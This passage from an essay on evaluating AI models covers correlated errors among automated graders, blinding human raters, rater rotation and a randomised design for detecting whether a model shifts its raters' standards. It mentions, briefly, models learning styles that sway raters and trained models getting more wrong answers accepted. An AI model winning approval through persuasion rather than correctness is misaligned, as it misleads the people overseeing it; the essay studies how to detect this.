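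A grader that reads a whole conversation can also react to what others said in it. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had models answer questions after reading the views of six invented people. Six graders then scored each final answer twice, once on its own and once with those views visible. On questions about common misconceptions, one grader raised its scores after seeing the views when the six people were right and lowered them when they were wrong. Four graders did the reverse, and one barely changed. Averaging the graders' scores could make the discussion look harmless because the shifts partly cancel out.

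This kind of carry-over lasts only while the old score is in the prompt. A developer can delete the score and ask again, but can't make a human grader forget one. Most automated graders also never receive a reply to their verdict, as *Jagged Judges* (2026) notes, but that would change if, for example, users could argue with an automated moderator's decision.

### Wrong in the same places

Using several graders makes up for the faults of one to the extent that they make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had Jev, Perplexity Decider and three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek apply the same criteria to answers that people had already scored. They then took 84 of Jev's most confident errors and looked at the three language models' verdicts on the same items.

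Of these 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with an expected 50.3% based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human score. For Perplexity Decider's confident errors, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%. Taking the middle verdict of a group of graders was never clearly more accurate than using the best grader alone.

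Some of these errors are debatable. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 were on answers that several people had rated, and the raters had disagreed about 62 of those. The automated graders also lacked whatever unwritten conventions the human raters followed. But if a team treats the human scores as its standard, a second automated grader helps little if it departs from those scores in the same way as the first.

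A small calculation shows why adding graders doesn't help. Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10, every grader overrates its style by one point, and each grader also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The average score from n graders is then:

average = 6 + 1 + (average of n independent errors)

| Number of graders | Expected score | Spread of the average (standard deviation) | Typical total error |
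|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.33 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Averaging cancels out the graders' independent errors but not the error they share. With 100 graders, the average will almost always fall between 6.8 and 7.2, so the result looks precise but is still wrong by a point.

Shared errors also make a panel's agreement less informative. If the errors of k graders have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine graders, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt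 styles did not eliminate the shared errors.

### Checking people with graders

Automated graders can reveal when human raters have misunderstood the task. *Auto-Features* (2026) describes a project in which 44 annotators matched phrases in car adverts to a list of features. A language model repeated the work on all 5,440 records. Two annotators agreed with the model far less than people usually agreed with one another, and a manual review confirmed that both had misread the task. Removing them raised the agreement between people and the model slightly, from 0.687 to 0.693 on a scale corrected for chance. Removing the annotators who disagree most with the model would normally raise agreement with it, so this increase is not evidence that the data improved.

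Detecting a model's gradual influence on its raters is harder. A developer could freeze a grader's version and prompt and compare its scores with the raters' over several months. Suppose human approval rises from 60% to 75% while the grader's approval of the same answers rises from 60% to 62%. The raters may have become more lenient, or the model may have improved in a way the grader can't detect or learned a style that sways only people. Low agreement between grader and raters on individual answers is also hard to interpret when people disagree with each other, as with the noisy product scores of Morabito and colleagues.

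If the two rates rise together, the raters may still have shifted, because the same feature of the answers could sway both the raters and the grader. The risk is greatest when the grader is the model under evaluation or a close relative. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical conversations they had produced, and generally placed their own higher than outside graders did. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), by contrast, found no significant favouritism towards a grader's own model family across 77,481 decisions. Where self-preference exists, raters who come to share the model's preferences will agree more with the grader, so their drift will appear as an improvement in the check.

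Using a grader from an unrelated model family reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies share some errors. Developers also need to test the grader on answers whose quality they know. Guerra and colleagues did this with four open models, which gave correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.32. When the prompt included the right answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. Graders are thus most dependable where an answer key exists, and developers can also use the key to check human raters directly.

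## What does blinding hide from an evaluator, and when does the subject give it away?

Many qualities that people rate have no answer key, but evaluators can still reduce bias by blinding raters, which means hiding information that could influence their scores. In a drug trial, researchers usually hide who received the drug. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) lists 11 groups they might hide this from, including patients, doctors, statisticians and the writers of the final paper. The paper treats blinding as a matter of degree, because hiding one fact from one group can help even if everyone else knows it.

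### Four things to hide

An evaluator of AI models can hide four kinds of information from raters:

| What to hide | Bias this removes | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Scoring a model by its reputation | Remove names and logos |
| Hypothesis | Scoring to fit what the evaluators hope to find | Don't say which version should be better, or at what |
| Order in time | Assuming that later work must be better | Mix answers from old and new versions in one queue |
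| Other raters' scores | Copying colleagues and drifting together | Collect each score before any discussion |

These protections depend on one another. If raters know that a new version arrives every Monday, removing its name hides very little. The observers in O'Leary and colleagues' study could not have acted on the prediction they heard if the classroom tapes had been unlabelled and in random order.

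### Do assessors who know the treatment see more benefit?

The best medical evidence comes from trials in which two people assessed the same patients, one knowing the treatment and the other not. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected such trials in three reviews. Monaghan and colleagues' summary of the results reports that, on average, assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect by 36% for yes-or-no outcomes, 27% for the time until an event, and 68% for scores on a scale.

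These percentages come from different measures, so they are not comparable with one another. For yes-or-no outcomes, the underlying measure is:

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessors

Each odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without treatment, so a result below 1 means that unblinded assessors saw more benefit. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) gives Hróbjartsson's result for subjective yes-or-no outcomes as 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). Suppose a treatment does nothing and half of all patients fail to recover. With a result of 0.64, unblinded assessors would record failure in 50% of untreated patients but only 39% of treated ones.

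For scores on a scale, the difference was 0.23 standard deviations. This is a 68% exaggeration only because blinded assessors found small effects, about a third of a standard deviation.

Page and colleagues also pooled four studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes, and found no sign of bias (ratio 1.01, 0.90 to 1.13). An assessor who hopes that a drug works may see less anxiety in a patient's face, but is unlikely to misjudge whether the patient is alive. However, the 0.64 comes from comparing two assessments of the same patients, whereas the 1.01 comes from comparing separate trials, some with blinded assessors and some without, which may have differed in other ways.

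Two later reviews combined more of this research and rated how certain each result was. They are *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) and *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024). The table gives their ratios for unblinded assessors and yes-or-no outcomes.

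| Review | Evidence | Ratio (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitre and colleagues | Both kinds of assessor in the same trial | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | Moderate |
| Pitre and colleagues | Separate trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | Low |
| Pitre and colleagues | Separate trials, adjusted for other differences | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | Very low |
| Wang and colleagues | Subjective outcomes only | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) | High |

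The adjusted figure of 1.04 comes from a single study. It suggests that less careful trials may both skip blinding and report larger effects, but its interval includes a modest bias in either direction.

The main evidence against a large effect is the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020). It compared trials with and without blinded patients, healthcare providers and assessors, and found no evidence of an average difference in estimated treatment effects for any of the three. Moustgaard and colleagues say blinding may matter less than people believe, or differences between the trials and imprecise estimates may have hidden its effect. They recommend repeating the study and continuing to blind in the meantime. Hróbjartsson is one of its authors, so the conflicting findings do not come from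 opposing groups of researchers.

A real bias could vanish from such an average because of differences between trials, but also because unblinded assessors don't always favour the new treatment. In some trials comparing a new oral form of a drug for an eye infection with the usual intravenous form, the ratio was 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82). The interval just includes 1, but the assessors may have expected the intravenous drug to work better. Pooling trials like these with more typical ones brings the average closer to 1.

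Reviewers also have to work out from published reports who was blind, and often can't. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 125 trials in which some of the people involved knew the treatments and someone had to assess the outcome. In 51% of them, the report did not make clear whether the assessors knew too. If the true ratio were 0.69 and reviewers misclassified 30% of the trials in each group, the comparison would give a ratio of about 0.86, because each group would contain many trials that belong in the other.

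The comparisons within a trial deserve the most weight, since blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients receiving the same treatment. These trials may still be unrepresentative, because researchers may use two sets of assessors when they already suspect a bias. The results for subjective outcomes are more relevant here, since scoring a chatbot's answer for helpfulness is a subjective judgement. They give good reason to expect a bias in unblinded ratings of AI models, though not necessarily of the same size.

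### Fighting ants

Observers also have to interpret animal behaviour. Ants usually tolerate members of their own colony and attack strangers, and biologists test this by putting ants together and recording aggression. An ant that opens its jaws may be threatening another ant or asking it for food. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* (van Wilgenburg and Elgar, 2013) compared experiments in which the observers knew which ants came from the same colony with experiments in which they did not.

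Observers who didn't know which colony the ants came from reported fighting between nestmates in 11 of 15 experiments (73%). Those who could know reported it in 9 of 42 (21%). The measured difference between how ants treat nestmates and strangers was 1.38 standard deviations in the blind experiments and 2.76 in the others. Knowing the colony seems to have led observers to overlook fights they did not expect.

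The experiments involved different species and methods, which could explain part of the gap. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar also counted every experiment with no reported blinding as unblinded, so they may have misclassified some blinded ones. Such errors would probably have narrowed the gap rather than created it.

Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, matched each blind experiment in evolutionary biology with a similar unblinded one. The unblinded experiment found the larger effect in 53 of 83 pairs, and effects were about 27% larger without blinding. They also searched thousands of other papers. The unblinded papers reported a higher share of statistically significant results, but exact p-values, where given, did not differ detectably between blind and unblinded papers. Holman and colleagues stress that these findings are all correlational.

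They also point out that blinding restrains people who don't do any scoring. A researcher who knows which samples are which can stop collecting data as soon as the result looks good, or drop inconvenient outliers. An analyst comparing two AI models can do the same, unless a colleague replaces the models' names with codes until the analysis is finished.

### When a drug gives itself away

Blinding can fail even if nobody reveals who received which treatment, because patients may work out from a drug's effects what they have taken. This is called functional unblinding, and psychedelic drugs are the extreme case. In one study, participants recognised LSD 96% of the time and the placebo every time. In another trial, participants named their treatment correctly in 93.6% of first sessions.

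*Psychedelics 'promising but not prime time,' say researchers* (Giroday, 2026) describes a review of 112 psychedelic trials by Orsini, Rosenblat and colleagues. They found that blinding failed for more than 90% of people in trials of psilocybin, LSD and ayahuasca. Only 33 of the 112 trials had checked whether blinding had worked. They also found that unblinding was widespread among both raters and participants.

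Szigeti (2025) separates two ways that unblinding can exaggerate a drug's benefit. Patients who recognise the drug may improve because they expect to, and patients who recognise the placebo may do worse because they are disappointed. A comparison of two chatbots could be biased in both directions too, if raters score one model higher because they recognise it as a famous one, or the other lower because they know it is last year's.

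People recognise a treatment more easily when its effects are stronger and when they have something to compare it with. In *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception*, participants took a placebo, 10 micrograms of LSD and 20 micrograms in separate sessions. At the end of a session, they identified the 20-microgram dose 61% of the time and the 10-microgram dose 38% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. When they looked back over all the sessions at the end of the study, these figures rose to 73% and 50%. Neither result for the 10-microgram dose was significantly above chance. Raters who have seen several models may likewise recognise a style they could not identify at first.

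Researchers can also give the control group an active placebo, a drug with noticeable effects of its own. According to Szigeti, the sedative midazolam maintains blinding well enough in ketamine trials, whereas an inactive placebo does not. The placebo's effects have to closely match those of the drug being tested. *Effect of psilocybin therapy on suicidal ideation, attempts, and deaths* describes a psilocybin trial that used niacin, a vitamin, as the control, and staff still guessed the treatment correctly in 28 of 29 cases.

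Another psilocybin trial gave everyone the drug and varied the dose, which partly blinded the staff who sat with patients. *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety* reports that these staff guessed the size of each dose on a ten-point line, averaging 7.0 for the high dose and 1.7 for the low one. But they placed more than 13% of the high doses at 4 or below, and more than 12% of the low doses at 4 or above. Five of the eight staff members surveyed were also wrong about the study's design.

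### Raters at the end of a telephone

If patients can tell what they took, researchers can still keep the raters away from the drug session. *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for the treatment of resistant major depressive disorder (PsiDeR)* describes a planned trial in which raters from outside the immediate study team ask patients not to say anything that might reveal which treatment they think they had.

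The company Mind Medicine went further in a trial of MM120, a form of LSD, for generalised anxiety disorder. *Do Central Raters Remain Blinded in a Large Psychedelic Clinical Trial?* (Muniz, 2025) describes the trial, in which 198 adults received either a placebo or a single dose of the drug at one of four strengths. Raters interviewed them by audio call and scored their anxiety and depression. Each visit had a randomly assigned rater, who did not know the treatment, the participant's details or which visit it was. A rater who doesn't know whether a call comes before or after the dose has less reason to expect an improvement.

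After each interview, raters said whether they thought the participant had received the drug or the placebo, and how sure they were. Four weeks after the dose, when the trial measured its main outcome, they chose "unable to discern" on 71% of the questionnaires. On 12%, they were certain that the participant had received the drug.

Muniz also reports that raters answered "unable to discern" on over 80% of all questionnaires. That figure is less impressive because it includes interviews from before the dose. The 198 people had five visits each after the dose, which can account for at most 990 of the 1,586 questionnaires, so at least 596 (38%) date from before it. If raters marked all of those "unable to discern", an overall figure of 80% would mean about 68% after the dose, close to the 71% at week four.

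Even the 71% measures how sure the raters felt, not how often they were right. People who say they can't tell may still guess better than chance when pressed. Four in five participants received the drug, so a rater who always guessed "drug" would have been right about 80% of the time without noticing anything. Muniz also worked for Mind Medicine, which has an interest in showing that its trial was sound. The result is encouraging, especially compared with the staff who correctly guessed 28 of 29 treatments, but outside researchers would need the right and wrong guesses for each dose to judge it properly.

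Keeping the raters blind also did not blind the participants. If a participant recognised the drug, felt hopeful and described less anxiety on the telephone, even a perfectly blind rater would have recorded less anxiety.

### Measuring whether a blind has held

Researchers often summarise people's guesses with Bang's blinding index, which they calculate separately for each treatment:

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"

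The index is 1 if everyone guesses right, −1 if everyone guesses wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. Suppose 100 raters read unlabelled answers from model A and say whether A or B wrote them. If 45 name A, 15 name B and 40 don't know, the index is (45 − 15) ÷ 100 = 0.30. The index would also be 0.30 if 30 raters recognised the model, 30 guessed at random and split evenly, and 40 said they didn't know.

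An index of 0.30 for model A alone does not prove that raters recognise it, because they may simply name A more often whatever they read. The evaluator also needs the index for model B:

| | Name A | Name B | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters shown A | 45 | 15 | 40 | 0.30 |
| Raters shown B, if they recognise the models | 15 | 45 | 40 | 0.30 |
| Raters shown B, if they just favour the name A | 45 | 15 | 40 | −0.30 |

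In real trials too, blinding can fail more in one group than in the other. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* reports the guesses of 278 women who had either a minor procedure on the lining of the womb or a sham version. Of the 139 who had the real procedure, 89 guessed right and 18 guessed wrong, which gives an index of 0.51. Of the 139 who had the sham, 72 guessed right and 40 guessed wrong, which gives an index of 0.23. Both groups had some idea which version they had received, but the real procedure was easier to recognise.

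Small samples can't show that a blind has held. In *Enhancing the response inhibition skill of soccer players with repeated tDCS*, 12 players received mild electrical stimulation of the brain. Five guessed correctly, four guessed wrongly and three were unsure, so the index was 0.08. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.40 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with both a successful blind and a serious failure. The interval for the 100 raters of model A is narrower, at roughly 0.16 to 0.44.

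An index of zero corresponds to random guessing only when raters have two options. If they choose among four models and 60 of the 100 guess at random, about 15 will be right and 45 wrong, giving an index of −0.30. An index of 0.30 would then be 0.60 above chance, so comparing it with zero would greatly understate how well raters recognise the model.

A harder problem is that people may guess from the result. *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression* reports that 26 patients correctly guessed they were on the placebo, and 20 of them cited their lack of improvement, with or without mentioning side effects. A rater may similarly think "this is excellent, so it must be the new model". A correct guess based on the quality of the answer doesn't show a fault in the blinding. Monaghan and colleagues note that the main reporting guidelines for clinical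 trials stopped recommending tests of blinding partly for this reason.

Evaluators of AI models can avoid some of these problems by asking raters to give reasons for their guesses and by choosing answers of equal quality for the test. It also makes sense to have a separate group of similar raters guess the model, since raters who know they will have to guess may look for clues while they score.

### Hiding a model behind its own prose

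Evaluators can easily hide a chatbot's name, but its answers may mention the company that trained it or show habits such as favourite openings, frequent headings or a typical way of refusing. Raters who have worked with the model for months could recognise it from a single paragraph. We can't use the psychedelic trials to estimate how often that happens, because a drug's effects and a prose style are very different cues. Evaluators have to measure it with the raters and models they use.

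How much recognition matters depends on what raters do with it:

bias in favour of A = (share who think A's answers are A's − share who think B's answers are A's) × bonus for being thought to be A

In the example where raters recognise both models, the shares are 45% and 15%. If raters give half a point more to an answer they believe is A's, A gains (0.45 − 0.15) × 0.5 = 0.15 points. That would reverse the ranking if B were really better by 0.1 points.

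Training could make the problem worse. If raters reward answers they recognise as coming from a well-liked model, RLHF would strengthen whatever made those answers recognisable, such as a turn of phrase. Another company's model could get the same higher ratings by learning to use the phrase.

Evaluators can remove more of the clues by standardising the answers. They can delete the model's references to itself, strip out headings, bold type and emoji, or have another model rewrite all the answers in one style. Each step removes something users would have seen. A table may be the best part of an answer about train times, and code without its indentation may not run. Rewriting is the riskiest step because raters then score the work of two models, and the second may have corrected a mistake, introduced one or turned a hesitant answer into a confident one.

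A sensible compromise is to have different groups of raters score the original and normalised versions. Suppose A leads B by 0.4 points in the original format and by 0.1 after normalisation. The 0.3-point difference may come from useful formatting, from formatting that merely impresses, or from raters recognising A. To measure the effect of a name, evaluators can keep the text the same and switch the names, as Marioriyad and colleagues did with invented labels for automated graders. If the same answer scores half a point higher under A's name, the name accounts for the difference.

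Medical researchers have found other ways to cope with a blind that leaks, and some of them could work here:

- The equivalent of an active placebo is to instruct model B to write in A's style. This leaves the formatting in place and makes it a poorer clue, but B may write worse under the instruction than it normally would.
- *Modifying Informed Consent to Help Address Functional Unmasking in Psychedelic Clinical Trials* (2025) describes trials that told participants less about the study's design. This raises ethical problems when people are taking a powerful drug. It raises fewer when they are reading chatbot answers, although raters who handle disturbing material still need a warning.
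- Researchers can make sure that everyone is equally unblinded. *Psychedelic Therapy vs Antidepressants for the Treatment of Depression* (2026) compares psychedelic therapy with antidepressants that patients knew they were taking. Naming every model in an evaluation would be the equivalent, but it works less well there because some names are worth more than others.

The choice of rater matters as much as the method. In the open trials that Kahan and colleagues examined, assessors were reported as blind in 71% of trials with independent assessors, 24% where a doctor or carer assessed the outcome, and 5% where patients assessed themselves. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found a higher rate, with blinded assessors in 44 of 52 trials, even though therapy is hard to disguise. An outside rater who sees only text has a much better chance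 of staying blind than an engineer who built the model or a customer who pays for it, since they can hardly avoid knowing which model it is.

### What a blind rater still sees

If blinding works perfectly, the belief term in the score equation is the same for every model, but presentation still affects the score because the rater has to read the answer. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were blind in this sense, yet they accepted many more of the wrong answers the model wrote after training than of those it wrote before. That result could have occurred even with a blinding index of zero.

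Blinding doesn't undo carry-over either. Suppose a rater has spent two months with model A and has come to like short paragraphs and firm conclusions. In a blind comparison, the rater will favour A's answers without knowing which model wrote them. Because the rater prefers the style, another model that writes the same way will benefit too, and switching the names won't reveal the preference.

To measure how much a persuasive style adds, evaluators can give blinded raters the same wrong answer in a confident tone and a plain one. If 60% accept the confident version and 45% accept the plain one, the confident tone raised acceptance by 15 percentage points. Evaluators also have to check that both versions make the same claims. If the plain version admits doubt, it gives raters true information that the confident one lacks, so the difference is no longer due to tone alone.

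## Can rotating raters reveal that a model has shifted them?

If months of work with one model have changed a rater's standards, a rater who has never seen the model should score the same answers differently. This is one argument for rater rotation, replacing or reassigning raters on a schedule so that nobody works with one model for long. Rotation limits how much influence can build up, and each change of staff allows old and new raters to score the same answers in the same week.

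Suppose the outgoing raters give a set of saved answers an average of 7.6 out of 10, and their replacements give the same answers 7.0. The model may have made the outgoing raters more generous, or they may have been more generous from the start. They have also had more practice, may be tired, and are the people who chose to stay in the job. Medical researchers and accounting regulators have tried changing the evaluator, and their results are hard to interpret for similar reasons.

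### Two raters for every patient

In trials of antidepressants, site raters work at the clinic that recruits the patients. Central raters interview them remotely and don't have to worry about enrolling enough patients. According to *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis*, 8 to 10 central raters can replace the 60 to 75 site raters in a 30-site trial, which makes it easier to train them all to one standard.

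*Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial* (Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues, 2010) compared site raters with central raters. At the start of the trial, a week later and at the end, each patient had one interview with a site rater and one by video with a central rater. Neither rater knew the other's score. Site raters found that 28% of the patients on placebo had responded, meaning that their depression scores had fallen by more than half, while central raters found that 14% had. The average improvement on placebo was 7.5 points according to site raters and 3.2 according to central raters.

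Site raters scored patients as more depressed than central raters did at the start of the trial, but the two sets of scores did not differ significantly at the end. The scores therefore give little reason to think that site raters had grown fond of their patients and saw progress that wasn't there. A patient needed a score above 17 from the site rater to enter the trial, and central raters gave 35% of those admitted a score below 17.

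Site raters had a reason to inflate the first score. *Innovations in Clinical Research Design and Conduct in Psychiatry* describes how investigators may do this, deliberately or not, so that borderline patients qualify. A patient who deserves a 16 might get a 19 at the start and an accurate 12 at the end, so the records would show an improvement of seven points when the real improvement was four. Consistent with this, Kobak and colleagues found no significant difference in scores among the patients whom both raters judged eligible.

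But honest raters could produce much the same pattern. Every score contains error, and a trial that admits only patients with high site scores will admit many whose site scores were too high by chance. The central rater's error is independent, so the central score will usually be lower. Keeping only patients with two high scores selects for upward errors in both, which makes the raters look more alike than they are. Choosing which essays to rescore based on their old scores causes the same problem.

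The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether knowing a patient changes a rater's standards. Kobak also worked for a company that supplies central raters. AI developers can easily create the same illusion by building a test set from prompts on which the old model scored badly. Some of those scores will have been low by chance, so the next version will seem better even if it is identical.

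Later trials make it harder to assume that outside raters are more accurate. *A comparative analysis between site-based and centralized ratings and patient self-ratings* (Targum, Wedel and colleagues) reports a trial of buspirone combined with melatonin. The combination beat placebo on the site raters' scores (p = 0.030), but not on the central raters' scores or the patients' own ratings. *Magnitude of change with antidepressants and placebo in antidepressant clinical trials* (Khan, Faucett and Brown, 2014) gives the p-value for the central raters' scores as 0.124.

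Site raters may have noticed real changes because they knew the patients, or they may have guessed who was taking the drugs. The contrast could also be due to chance. The two p-values correspond to test statistics of about 2.2 and 1.5, which are not far apart even though only one is statistically significant.

Khan and colleagues also describe a 2008 trial by Oren and colleagues in which a different remote rater interviewed the patient at each visit, without knowing what stage the trial had reached, much as in the MM120 trial. Escitalopram, an established antidepressant, did not do significantly better than placebo. A rater who meets each patient once can't become attached to them, but also can't notice that someone who used to mumble now speaks clearly. Still, more than half of the trials of approved antidepressants have failed to show that the drug works better than placebo, so this result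 is weak evidence against rotation.

### Auditors and inspectors who keep coming back

Accountants have argued for decades about whether to rotate auditors, and Lennox (2014) sets out the main arguments in *Auditor tenure and rotation*. An auditor who checks the same company for years may come to trust its managers too much, and a successor may notice problems the first auditor missed. But the successor knows less about the business, and an auditor who expects to leave soon has less reason to learn about it. Some countries require companies to change their audit firm, while others require only a change of the partner in charge. Austria introduced firm rotation in 2001 and abandoned it three years later. Lennox finds the reasons governments gave for such reversals unpersuasive.

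Research on auditor rotation is just as divided. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) examined 128 studies and classed 43 as favourable to rotation, 41 as unfavourable, 33 as neutral and 11 as mixed. Results were more favourable in countries that required firms to rotate, such as Italy, but in Indonesia and South Korea audit quality fell under firm rotation and recovered after its repeal. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) found evidence in favour of firm rotation after the European Union introduced it.

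Many of the unfavourable studies come from the United States, which has never required firm rotation, so they compare long and short relationships that companies and auditors chose for themselves. This comparison is flawed because, as Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey point out in *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, auditors tend to drop their more aggressive clients, and the relationships that last involve better-behaved companies. Rating teams have a similar problem if people who dislike a model's answers leave the project sooner.

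Changing only the partner in charge of an audit seems to make little difference. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes two American studies that found no significant fall in reporting quality over partners' five-year terms. One of them found some evidence that audits got worse when a new partner took over.

Bowlin and colleagues avoided self-selection by randomly assigning participants in a laboratory experiment to rotate partners or keep the same one. Participants played either managers, who could report aggressively and make claims about their reporting, or auditors, who decided whether to believe the claims and whether to pay for a thorough check. When auditors assessed how likely the claims were to be true, those in long relationships became too trusting, and rotation helped. When they assessed how likely the claims were to be false, the rotating auditors trusted too much instead.

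If raters of AI models behave the same way, replacing them might help when the question on the form is "Is this answer correct?" and hurt when it is "What is wrong with this answer?" Nobody seems to have tested this. A test would be cheap, and changing the question costs much less than replacing the raters.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factory working conditions. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, but also when the team had less experience or training. Moving skilled auditors between factories should therefore work better than replacing them with beginners.

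Fewer violations could also mean that the factory had improved since the last visit. Ball, Siemsen and Shah's *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017) avoided this ambiguity by using product recalls, which an inspector's leniency can't directly change. It covered 4,767 inspections of medical device plants and 2,863 recalls, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). Inspection results predicted later recalls, but became unreliable as the same investigator returned to a plant. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third.

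The researchers used existing records, so part of the pattern could arise if familiar investigators tended to return to troublesome plants. Their estimate that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year assumes that familiarity is the cause. In Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Siemsen suggests that a plant may relax its own standards once its managers know the investigator. RLHF could have a similar effect, because training on lenient scores does less to discourage a model's mistakes.

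### Newcomers' standards move too

A test that compares old raters with new ones assumes that newcomers' standards stay the same over time. The best evidence against this assumption comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They analysed 1.26 million blind votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where people can also vote that both answers are bad. All the votes were on pairs of models whose versions did not change between May 2023 and August 2024.

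For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It rose in each of 14 pairs with many votes both early and late, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Controlling for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty barely changed the trend. People who voted over at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Each month's newcomers were also 1.25 points more likely than the previous month's to reject both answers on their first recorded vote.

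Chen and colleagues think better AI raised everyone's expectations, including those of people who had never voted on the site. They identified voters by network address and could not see what other AI systems people had used or the text of the prompts, so harder prompts of a kind they didn't measure could explain part of the rise. But any explanation has to account for newcomers who were harsher when they arrived.

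This would weaken a simple rotation test. If both rates held for six months, regular voters would become 11.4 points harsher, but people arriving at the end would already be 7.5 points harsher than earlier arrivals. Comparing the two groups would show a shift of only about 4 points. The rates come from different groups of voters, so this is a rough calculation, but the error could be large.

The shift was similar for most models. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend for 18 frequently judged models fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Evaluators can therefore use old models that stay in the evaluation to correct absolute scores for a general rise in standards, but the correction would also remove any influence that all the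 models have in common.

### A randomised test

A better test assigns raters to a model at random and follows both groups over the same weeks. Chen and colleagues propose a close relative of this experiment as the most direct test of their own explanation. For a test of one model's influence, the evaluators would:

1. Collect anchor items from several models, including good and bad work.
2. Have every rater score the anchors before seeing the model, unlabelled and in random order among ordinary answers.
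3. Draw lots to decide which raters work with the model for the next six weeks. The others do similar work, for the same hours, without it.
4. Give both groups the same instructions, breaks, pay and feedback.
5. Have both groups score the anchors again in the same week.
6. Compare how much each group's scores changed.

Here is an invented result:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who worked with the model | 7.0 | 7.6 | +0.6 |
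| Other raters | 7.0 | 7.1 | +0.1 |

carry-over = change in exposed raters − change in other raters = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

Subtracting the other raters' change from the exposed raters' change removes the effects of practice, fatigue and the general rise in standards, even if the two groups started with different averages. The comparison needs final scores from people who leave the project, because otherwise the exposed group may end up containing mostly raters who like the model.

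The raters won't all change by the same amount. Suppose the standard deviation of their changes is 0.8 points and each group has 20 people. The standard error of the difference is then 0.8 × √(2/20), or about 0.25. The 95% interval runs about two standard errors either side of 0.5, from roughly 0.0 to 1.0, so the evaluators could not tell a serious shift from almost none.

They can work out in advance how many raters they need for an 80% chance of detecting a given effect at the usual 5% threshold:

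raters per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

For an effect of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, this gives about 41 raters per group. With 20 per group, the chance of detecting the effect is about 50%. Detecting a shift of 0.25 would take about 161 per group, which is more than many projects employ.

Using more anchors can be cheaper than hiring more raters. Suppose each rater scores ten anchors and the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of 1.5. That error accounts for 2 × 1.5² ÷ 10 = 0.45 of the total variance of 0.64 in a rater's change. With 40 anchors it accounts for 0.11, so the standard deviation of the change falls to about 0.55 and about 20 raters per group are enough.

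### Keeping the anchors hidden and the raters apart

Raters may remember an answer they scored six weeks earlier, especially a funny or terrible one, so the evaluators can prepare two matched sets of anchors and have half of each group start with one set and half with the other. They should also choose anchors without considering the scores those anchors received in the past, or account for those scores in the analysis.

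In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this (2026)*, two annotators labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, including 80 that were shown a second time as hidden repeats. One annotator gave the same label both times in 61 cases and the other in 67. The first switched to the label "annoying" three times and away from it four times, and the second switched to it twice and never away. These switches show no steady drift, but there were too few to rule out a moderate one. The annotators saw the examples in random order, so any drift should have affected different groups of papers about equally.

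Anchors at the start and end of a project measure only the overall change. Mou and colleagues describe one photograph labeller who improved over the first few pictures, was almost perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. Spreading anchors throughout the work would reveal changes like these, and another round of anchors two weeks after the raters stop seeing the model would show whether the shift lasts.

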